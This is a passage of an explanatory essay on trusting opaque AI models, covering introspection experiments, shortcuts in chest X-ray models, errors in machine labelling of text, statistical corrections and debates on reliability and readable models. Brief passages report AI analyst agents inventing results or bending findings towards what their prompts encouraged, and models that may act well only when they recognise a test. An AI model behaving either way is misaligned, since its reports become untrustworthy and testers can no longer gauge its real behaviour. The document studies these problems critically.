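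| Gemma 3 before its training as an assistant | about 40% | | 42.3% |

The last row shows why false alarms must be counted. The model reported 40% of planted concepts, but it was just as likely to report a concept when there was none. The third row shows the effect of removing a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests. The model then noticed far more concepts, with a modest rise in false alarms. Training the model to refuse had apparently also made it deny having thoughts, so its denials are weak evidence too.

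The same paper traces how the detection works. By default, certain features in the later layers push the model towards answering "no". A planted concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these later features. Naming the concept relies on mostly different mechanisms in even later layers. This fits the finding, cited in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), that models notice a disturbance far more reliably than they identify it.

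One worry is that planting a concept might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by planting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reports little general bias in a Qwen and a Llama model, though some similarly worded questions drew false claims at certain layers. The worry seems justified for smaller models, as *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes that the yes-or-no test is unreliable for them because a shift towards "yes" can look like detection.

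*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more serious objection. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so a correct answer can't show which of them the model had detected. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injected thought in these trials too, even when their instructions explained the difference. They seem to have detected that something was odd without being able to tell whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used, which might do better.

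The researchers found a similar flaw in an older type of experiment, in which a model learns from examples to predict a label calculated from its activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the words of the input did at least as well as the model, so success does not necessarily show self-knowledge. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

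Even passing all these tests would show only that a model can detect when a concept is active. To explain correctly how it added 36 and 59, the model would have to report how two paths combined, which none of these experiments test.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an ordinary justification. He wrote the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and in the next turn the model called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but added the pattern for bread to the model's activations before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as its own choice. Its account evidently drew on its earlier activations and not just on the text, but it was false, because Lindsey had written the word both times.

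## Interpreting data with an opaque model

People also use models to learn about the world, for example to find out whether a patient has a disease or whether one website attracts more hostile comments than another. When they can't tell how a model reaches its answers, they tend to judge it by its accuracy on test data. But an accurate model can still lead them to a false conclusion. It may rely on a pattern that holds only in the data at hand, or its few errors may fall mainly on one side of a comparison.

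### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

In 2020 several teams reported that AI models could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way to find out what the models learned. The training data combined 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, which other people had gathered from scientific papers and websites, with about 112,000 X-rays of patients without it from a single American hospital.

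Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore revealed the answer. For example, X-rays carry a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the collections. A shortcut is a cue like this one that predicts the right answer in the data at hand but has no bearing on the question, which here is whether the patient is ill.

The models did well on new X-rays from the same two collections, but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked for other explanations. Simpler models did no better, so the network's complexity didn't explain the drop. The scientific papers might have shown more obvious cases of the disease than the Spanish hospitals saw, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

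Saliency maps often highlighted the markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of the COVID-19 collection raised the predicted odds of disease, and a marker typical of the other collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, apparently because technicians had positioned patients differently in the two collections.

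Testing a model in another hospital can miss shortcuts that work in both places. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy in both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from either source. The difference in positioning also appeared in both datasets. Since half of the performance had already disappeared in the Spanish test and shortcuts probably accounted for some of the rest, the researchers concluded that less than half of the original performance came from signs of the disease.

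These models are no longer current. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically usable models a year into the pandemic, and it names shortcuts as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, though the test covered only two kinds of shortcut. Models that DeGrave and colleagues had trained on images from a single Spanish region also did badly on images from elsewhere.

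Newer models still take shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a finding that six models trained on images and text perform better on X-rays that show a chest drain. Doctors insert these drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain is good at finding patients doctors have already diagnosed. Researchers often can't check for such cues in advance, because most public X-ray collections don't record machine settings or image processing, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

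A system that answers written questions about an X-ray can rely on the question instead of the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A language model that saw only the question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two systems that also received the X-ray. It was right 91.8% of the time on a set of questions where the correct answer was always yes.

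The researchers then kept each question but swapped in another patient's X-ray. As in DeGrave's experiment, changing the picture revealed problems that the accuracy figure did not show. One medical system, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes whatever the picture showed. Four systems did use the picture, but when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, they changed only about half of the answers they had originally got right. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%.

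### Race in an X-ray

Researchers identified the shortcut in the COVID-19 models after swapping the markers, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where they could not tell what the networks relied on. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task generally thought impossible for human experts. They measured how often a network gives a higher score to a random patient from a racial group than to a random patient outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On chest X-rays, the results were 0.91 to 0.99.

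The researchers tried to find the cue by elimination. Body mass index predicted race with a score of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race after the researchers removed information about bone density, and after they filtered the images until no anatomy was recognisable. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also succeeded.

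Later research suggests that the circumstances in which images are taken help explain the predictions of race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and did not transfer well between institutions. They seemed to predict race by predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how sets of X-rays differ, found mostly differences in procedure and context, and concludes that these largely explain the predictions. That is plausible, but a difference between two sets of images is only a candidate explanation until someone alters it and the prediction changes. Any such explanation must also account for Gichoya's results within single hospitals.

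A model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, so researchers also have to compare its diagnoses across groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, did this for 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals. Each model scores an image and reports a finding if the score is above a threshold, which is the same for all patients. Within each hospital, the models were about equally good at ranking patients with a finding above patients without it, whatever their race. But the rate of false alarms differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, it differed significantly in 54 models, with a median gap of 6 per 100.

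Both results can be true because a model can rank the patients within each group equally well but give one group higher scores overall, so that more healthy patients in that group exceed the threshold. The gap appeared even when the researchers gave the image-processing network random weights and trained only a simple classifier on its output, so the gap doesn't depend on what the network had learned. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the threshold for each group before retraining a model, but they did not test a way to remove the gap.

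A correction made in one place may fail in another. One study found that models adjusted to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data. Haoran Zhang, one of the researchers, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough, according to MIT IMES's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

### A false difference from an accurate model

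Unequal false alarm rates can also produce a false research finding by making two groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose a researcher uses a language model to label hostile comments, to learn whether group A or group B writes more of them. In each group, 20% of the comments are hostile. The model finds 90% of the hostile comments in both groups, but wrongly flags 5% of the non-hostile comments in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because group B uses more sarcasm.

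| For every 1,000 comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 200 | 200 |
| Hostile and flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Not hostile but flagged | 40 | 120 |
| All flagged | 220 | 300 |
| Labels that are correct | 940 | 860 |

The model's labels give 22% for group A and 30% for group B, a difference that doesn't exist, even though 90% of the labels are correct on average. With 1,000 comments from each group, the difference would be highly significant in an ordinary statistical test. Collecting more comments would make the false difference look even more certain, because it would stay at 8 points while the margin of error shrank.

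Equal error rates are safer, but they can hide a real difference between groups. If 20% of one group's comments and 30% of the other's were harmful, a model that caught 90% of harmful comments and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones in both groups would flag 30% and 37.5% of comments overall. The true gap of 10 points would shrink to 7.5, and a small study might miss it.

### How often machine labels mislead researchers

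In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies and had 18 language models label the same texts, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with each set of machine labels.

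The machine labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time for the best models and about half the time for small ones. Baumann and colleagues call this LLM hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. It can happen by accident, because every researcher has to choose a model and a prompt.

The overall figure averages two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels show no difference and one for hypotheses where they show a difference. Someone who ignored the data and always reported no difference would have error rates of 0% and 100%, which also average 50%. By this measure, the small models were no more useful than always reporting no difference.

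Models missed real differences more often than they invented false ones. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some attempts to classify political ideology. It was highest, near 70%, for results close to the usual cut-off for statistical significance, partly because of the cut-off itself. If the result from human labels falls just on one side and the result from machine labels just on the other, that counts as an error even though the evidence is almost the same.

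Prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the researchers could explain. Yet by choosing among their models and prompts after seeing the results, they could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and reverse 68.3% of the real differences. Both findings can hold because changing a prompt makes little difference on average, but 18 models with at least five prompts each give at least 90 sets of labels, and someone who wants a particular result can report any one set that produces it.

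The study included versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Current models probably make fewer labelling errors, and Baumann and colleagues found that more accurate models carried less risk. But even highly accurate models led to some wrong conclusions, as in the example of the hostile comments.

### Correcting the labels with a random sample

A researcher can remove the false difference without finding out why the model errs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of reliable data with a large set of machine predictions. To estimate a rate, a researcher labels a random sample by hand and calculates:

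corrected rate = average machine label for all comments + average of (hand label − machine label) in the random sample

A label is 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. Suppose the researcher checks 100 random comments from group B, and the sample happens to match the whole group exactly. The model has missed 2 hostile comments, each of which counts as +1, and wrongly flagged 12 others, each of which counts as −1. The average correction is −10/100, or −0.10, so the corrected rate is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. In a similar sample of 100 from group A, the model has missed 2 and wrongly flagged 4, so the corrected rate is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20, the same as in group B.

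This works because each comment's hand label equals its machine label plus that label's error, so the average hand label equals the average machine label plus the average error. The researcher can calculate the average machine label directly and estimate the average error from the sample. The argument doesn't depend on how the model produces its labels, so it holds for any opaque model, even one that guesses.

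The method depends on the sample. If the researcher checks only comments that were difficult for the model, the estimated error will be too large. If someone has already adjusted the prompt to suit the checked comments, the estimated error will probably be too small. The hand labels also have to be right, because the method moves the estimate towards them. The method corrects only the rate, so the researcher still won't know which of the flagged comments are harmless.

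The cost is a larger margin of error. With 100,000 machine labels for group B and no correction, the researcher would report 30%, give or take 0.3 points, which is precise and wrong. With a correction from 100 hand labels, the estimate centres on the right answer, but the margin is about 7 points. When there are so many machine labels that their average is almost exact, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence is:

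margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / number of hand labels)

The table shows roughly how many hand labels each group in the example would need for a margin of 2 points.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 1,540 | 1,540 |
| Machine labels with the correction | 570 | 1,250 |
| The same, with a tuned weight | 500 | 880 |

Although the model is 86% accurate in group B, using it with the simple correction saves less than a fifth of the work there. The last row uses an improvement from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). The researcher multiplies the machine labels by a weight (here about 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B) everywhere they appear in the formula. The estimate is still correct on average for any fixed weight, and with a suitable one it varies no more than an estimate from hand labels alone. Researchers can plan the sample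 size with software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

Baumann and colleagues tested two correction methods of this kind. The methods brought false positives down to the intended rate, but raised the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. In the example, the researcher would miss a real difference of 8 points about half the time, because with 100 hand labels in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 8.5 points. Using 100 human labels and no machine labels kept false positives to around 10%. A researcher with few hand labels can therefore avoid most false discoveries, but can't expect to find small effects.

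### Many AI analysts and one dataset

Checking a sample by hand helps when a model labels comments as hostile, because people can judge hostility themselves. AI agents now also carry out whole analyses, from cleaning the data to writing the report. These are harder to check because there is often no agreed way to analyse a dataset.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 such analyses using four language models and three datasets. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found significant evidence that they were. Another dataset came from American election surveys, which the agents used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their declared ideology.

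All the agents working on a dataset received the same question and the same definition of the quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. The estimates in the election analyses it accepted still ranged from negative to positive, because the agents had made different but defensible choices, such as how many other viewer characteristics to adjust for and whether to combine surveys from different years.

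The instructions also affected what the agents reported. Agents strongly encouraged to find support for the hypothesis reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from the most strongly encouraged agents, against 23% from those with neutral instructions, but these rejections did not remove the effect.

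Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had only a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports a larger effect from giving agents personas with opposing beliefs. These agents often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields from political science to biology. The two experiments used different personas and questions, so it is unclear how much bias an ordinary user would introduce by revealing an opinion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can vary even between runs with identical settings, though it tested only one task on one dataset.

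Sometimes a single choice causes most of the disagreement. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents the same data from the New York Stock Exchange. To test whether the market had become more efficient, some agents measured how strongly price movements depended on earlier ones. The median estimate was a rise of 1.6% a year when agents ignored the direction of this relationship, and a fall of 0.6% when they kept it. Both calculations can be correct, because a measure that goes from −0.1 to −0.2 has fallen even though its size has grown.

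Researchers could ask agents to report every choice, but they may not know which choices to ask about. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 items from their agents' work, about a third of which fell outside their prepared list of choices. One choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

Each agent leaves code that anyone can read and rerun, but the code doesn't show why the agent chose one method over another. Someone who sees only one report also can't tell how many others the researcher discarded. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the whole range of results along with the exact prompts. The range would show readers when a conclusion depends on one arbitrary choice, though not which analysis is right.

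### The link between a model and the world

As Doboszewski and Elder summarise her view, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientific understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to be about. She argues that complexity and opacity do not in themselves limit it. The COVID-19 models fit this description, since there was good evidence that their scores tracked the source of an X-ray but poor evidence that they tracked the disease. A complete list of their computations would not have supplied the missing evidence.

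An opaque model can also have a strong link to the world. Doboszewski and Elder describe a project to find asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope, where a passing asteroid leaves a visible trail. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 trails, and a neural network trained on their work then found 2,487 more. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because astronomers already knew what trails look like and could reject the network's mistakes. (Whether a good record would justify believing the network without such checks is a separate question.)

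Black holes are a harder test because there is no independent picture to compare with the result. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but there are so few of them that very different pictures fit the same data. Software has to fill the gaps using assumptions about what the picture could look like.

One program, PRIMO, learns common patterns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and uses them as assumptions to fill in what the telescopes missed. Its picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 is about twice as sharp as the original from 2019. PRIMO is a machine-learning method, but it doesn't use a deep neural network and is less opaque than methods that do.

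How well PRIMO's pictures represent a real black hole depends on whether the simulations are right. For M87, a clear group of simulations matches the observations. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, astronomers compared simulations with 11 observed properties and found that no simulation matched them all. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran the simulation for longer. PRIMO could therefore give a misleading picture of Sagittarius A*, however well people understood the program. Deep networks that do the same job as existing methods are more opaque, but astronomers can compare their results with those from the existing methods.

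This supports Sullivan's claim that the link matters more than the opacity of the model. But it also shows that opacity can prevent scientists from repairing the link. The simulations of Sagittarius A* are so complex that astronomers can't tell whether the failures come from incomplete physics, a faulty measurement or a numerical error. Doboszewski and Elder consider this more troubling than the opacity of the machine-learning methods.

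A similar problem arose in cosmology. A network estimated the density of matter in simulated universes from a single galaxy, with an error as low as 10%, but failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Because the network is opaque, it is hard to say what it had learned from the first set. DeGrave and colleagues had to experiment on their models to show that the models relied on the markers. So people can learn from a model without understanding how it works if they have other evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon, but when that link fails, they may have to study the model's workings to find out why.

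Doboszewski and Elder recommend that astronomers who use opaque methods train them on varied data, record possible biases, and test them on objects already studied by other means. For other objects, they would trust a result only if independent methods agree with it. PRIMO's picture of M87 resembles the 2019 picture, but the resemblance is limited support because PRIMO's picture uses the same observations and an estimate of the black hole's mass that relies partly on the earlier analysis. Its finest details are smaller than the telescopes can resolve, so no other method can yet check them. The researchers who made the picture also published a version blurred to the telescopes' resolution, without the detail that depends on the simulations.

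## Whether a result can be trusted without knowing how it was reached

People can sometimes check an AI system's answer without trusting the system. If a chatbot claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, and it doesn't matter how the chatbot found them. Astronomers could also check the asteroid trails in the Hubble pictures. But a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will die within a year can't check a prediction in time to act on it, so she has to trust the system. Since she probably hasn't tested it herself, she also has to trust the people who made and tested it.

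### The argument for distrust

A critic of opaque systems could argue as follows:

1. A belief based on a process is justified only if the person who holds it has good reason to think the process is reliable in this case.
2. Only someone who knows how the process works can have such a reason.
3. Nobody knows how a large AI model works.
4. So beliefs based on the model's outputs are not justified.

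The third premise is close to true for most outputs, but the second is much weaker. People trusted their eyes long before anyone knew what a retina does, and most still can't explain how they see. If the second premise were true, almost nobody would be justified in believing there is a chair in front of them.

Many philosophers think reliability is what matters. Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In his illustration, a good cup of espresso makes it more likely that the next will be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

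In its pure form, this view rejects the first premise too, because the machine's owner needs no evidence that it is reliable, as long as it is. That is little help to someone deciding whether to use a model. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, therefore propose a stricter version for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. Scientists don't have to follow every step of a simulation, but they do need reasons to think it reliable, which can come from four sources:

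- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, in which scientists build several different models and see whether they agree.
- The record of past successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because an expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

Durán has since extended the approach beyond simulations, but some of these sources offer less support for a neural network. Engineers can verify that the software does the network's arithmetic correctly, but they have no equations for what a tumour looks like. Agreement between several networks is weaker evidence if they learned from the same data, since they may all have learned the same shortcut. Most of the support therefore has to come from validation and the track record.

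A record of accurate predictions can still give a lot of support. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a large share of these predictions are highly accurate, and he thinks people are justified in believing the next one.

Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends, because each source of reliability has to be reliable itself. But anyone who insists on understanding the mechanism has the same problem. For example, a researcher who explains a model with a sparse autoencoder needs reasons to trust the autoencoder.

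Knowing how a system works isn't enough to justify trust either. A lender's formula, for example, can be clear and still be bad at predicting who will repay. In its summary of work on medical AI that Durán co-wrote, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes the same conclusion about algorithms.

### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Defenders of opaque models in medicine often compare them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

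In medicine, a good test of a treatment is often better evidence than a plausible explanation of why it should work, and relying on such explanations has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting lung cancer, and dying, more often than those who took neither.

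The comparison is a strong objection to the second premise, but it doesn't show that the usual tests of AI models are good enough. In a randomised drug trial, researchers assign treatments at random and compare what happens to the patients. Most tests of diagnostic models only compare the model's answers with the correct ones, which measures accuracy but not whether patients end up healthier. A fair equivalent would randomly assign some patients to doctors who use the model.

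A doctor who prescribes lithium knows what sort of people took part in the trials and can judge whether her patient is like them. If an opaque model recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient affected the recommendation. Unlike lithium, which stays the same from year to year, a model can also change overnight if the company replaces it.

Treatment recommendations pose a further problem because they depend on priorities as well as facts. One treatment may offer a longer life and another less suffering. A model with an excellent record of predicting survival can still recommend the wrong treatment for a patient who cares more about comfort.

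### What 3,000 correct answers show

Suppose a model answers 3,000 test questions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.0497

That is just under 5%, and it would be lower for any higher error rate. So the test shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no errors, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the second premise.

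Trusting a result without knowing how it was reached requires assumptions about the test. Error Statistics' *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who described an approach that treats nature as a black box and judges an algorithm by how well it predicts. He wrote that the theory behind this approach assumes only that the data are independent draws from a single unknown distribution. This means that no case affects another and that all cases, including future ones, come from the same source.

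If the 3,000 questions are about X-rays of only 300 patients, with ten questions per patient, the trials may not be independent, because a model that misreads one image of a patient will probably misread the others. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to only 300 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 1%.

The source of the cases can also change. Suppose the model never makes a mistake on sharp images but gets 5% of blurred ones wrong. If 1% of the test images are blurred, its overall error rate is 0.05%, and it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without an error. A hospital with an old machine then starts using the model, and 30% of that hospital's images are blurred. The error rate there is 1.5%, 15 times the limit that the test seemed to establish.

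*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a real failure of this kind. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 37 seconds into its flight because its navigation software tried to store a number in a format that was too small for it. The software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently and produced a larger value for horizontal velocity. The software's record on Ariane 4 gave no evidence of how it would handle that value.

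The navigation software wasn't opaque the way a neural network is, and Durán notes that a formal check of the code would have caught the error. People can therefore have good reason to trust a process they don't understand, but understanding it is often the best way to find out when its track record no longer applies.

Even when conditions stay the same, it may be unclear which part of the record applies. Suppose the next patient is 84 years old, has a pacemaker, and is too ill to leave her bed, so that a technician X-rays her with a portable machine. The model made no errors on any of these groups in the test:

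| Group | Cases in the test | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Over 80 | 300 | 1% |
| Over 80 with a pacemaker | 30 | 9.5% |
| Over 80 with a pacemaker, portable machine | 3 | 63% |

The last group is the most like her but has only three cases, which is almost no evidence, while the first has plenty of cases but consists mostly of patients unlike her. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that saying how reliable a process is requires a method for choosing which cases to measure it on. Knowing something about the model would help. If researchers digitally added pacemakers to many X-rays and the model's accuracy didn't change, they would have a reason to ignore the pacemaker and use the larger group.

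An error rate also gives every mistake the same weight. Durán reports an objection from Paul Humphreys that a few egregious errors can undermine an algorithm's reliability even if they barely change its error rate. Durán's example is a facial recognition system that almost always identifies the right suspect but then picks out an innocent person. Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the grounds for thinking the system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

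It seems clearer to ask separately how often a system is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. If each correct answer saves £10 and each mistake costs £100,000, the system does more harm than good unless its error rate is below about 0.01%. Showing that the rate is that low would take roughly 30,000 trials without an error. But Humphreys is right that a single bad error can be important evidence. If the system misidentified the innocent person because he was wearing a mask, the error may reveal a class of cases that the tests left out.

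If a system behaves well only in situations that look like tests, three million successful trials are no more reassuring than 3,000. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. A language model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. Developers have reported that recent models sometimes write in their chain of thought that a situation looks like a test.

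Testers can make their questions look more like real ones, or check a random sample of the model's real work. Checking real work also shows when conditions have changed, but it finds errors only after they have happened. Researchers who can see inside the model can also look for features that represent being tested, suppress them, and see whether the behaviour changes. This may become one of the best practical reasons to study a model that already has an excellent record.

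### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read. Her main example is COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. She reports that a three-rule model that considers only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

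A simpler model also leaves less room for human error. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries. COMPAS also doesn't consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who could read the three rules would see at once that they don't include the current crime.

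Rudin rejects the usual alternative, which is to explain an opaque model with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, people could use it instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong 10% of the time. Even when the outputs match, the second model may reach them in a different way. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the COMPAS program's scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin says it is entirely possible that COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, rather than race itself.

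This is a good argument against treating an imitation as an explanation, but not against explanations that researchers have tested by changing the opaque model's own inputs.

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must always be less accurate. The American defence research agency DARPA published a well-known chart of this trade-off, but she points out that it was not based on any data. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are meaningful quantities, such as ages and past convictions. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find problems in the data, and the most accurate models they ended up with were simple.

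Other researchers have found a real difference in accuracy and chosen the readable model anyway. Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could safely go home, it would have sent home some of the people who most needed treatment.

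Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same extra care. Defenders of opaque models reply that the mistake would have been to use a prediction of deaths under existing care to decide who needed care. They are right, but that mistake is much easier to notice in a model that people can read.

When an opaque model is more accurate, choosing a readable one instead may harm people's health. If the opaque model misses 4% of tumours and the readable one misses 6%, the readable one will miss 200 more in every 10,000 patients with a tumour. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes decision that required a black box, but most of her experience was with criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance, where the data often come as tables.

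Her position is harder to defend for images and text. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but claims that some forms of interpretability can be built into image models without losing accuracy. With text, a task like summarising a contract can't be reduced to three rules. The most readable language models described earlier are tiny by commercial standards, and even they are only partly understood.

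But a decision that involves text doesn't have to be entirely opaque. Suppose a lender uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and count their missed payments, then puts the count into a published formula. An applicant can't see how the model reached its count, but she can check the count against her own records and apply the formula herself.

### Whether people are any less opaque

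People who demand explanations from AI systems often accept unexplained decisions from other people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill restates their argument as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that AI systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

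People are often wrong about why they did something, and can invent a sensible reason afterwards. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that, according to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people treat algorithms differently from human decision-makers because they mistakenly believe they understand how other people decide.

The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. Developers choose how to build a model and how much to publish about it, whereas nobody can redesign a judge's brain to make it easier to inspect. If developers can easily make a model more transparent, the opacity of judges is no reason not to. *Algorithmic and human decision making*, by Günther and Kasirzadeh, also defends a higher standard for algorithms in certain kinds of situations.

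One reason to hold AI models to a higher standard than doctors is that a patient can question a doctor. Her answers may be inaccurate, but they commit her to claims that her colleagues can check. If she says she refused an operation because of the patient's weak heart, they can examine the heart and ask why she approved the same operation for someone with a weaker one. A chatbot also answers questions, but its answers may have little to do with what it computed. However, researchers can rerun a model with one detail changed, which weakens this reason for a higher standard.

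It is reasonable to test a model on many more cases than we would a person, even if the two are equally opaque, because people's failings are familiar. Scientific American notes that humans are largely predictable to one another because they share the same human experience. Patients know that a doctor at the end of a night shift may be careless. They also know roughly how human abilities go together, so someone who can explain a rare heart condition can almost certainly read a thermometer. A few hundred exam questions can therefore tell us a lot about a doctor, but they tell us less about a model, which can solve hard problems and then fail at easy ones.

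Mistakes by a widely used model affect more people. They can also be harder to catch. A second opinion often corrects one doctor's misdiagnosis, but if both doctors use the same model, the second may get the same wrong answer.

People can also answer for their errors. A doctor can apologise, pay compensation or lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. A model can't do any of these things, but the people who build it and choose to use it can. This is a good argument for deciding in advance who is responsible for a model's mistakes, but a weaker one for requiring explanations, except where people need an explanation to work out who was at fault.

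### Practised judgment

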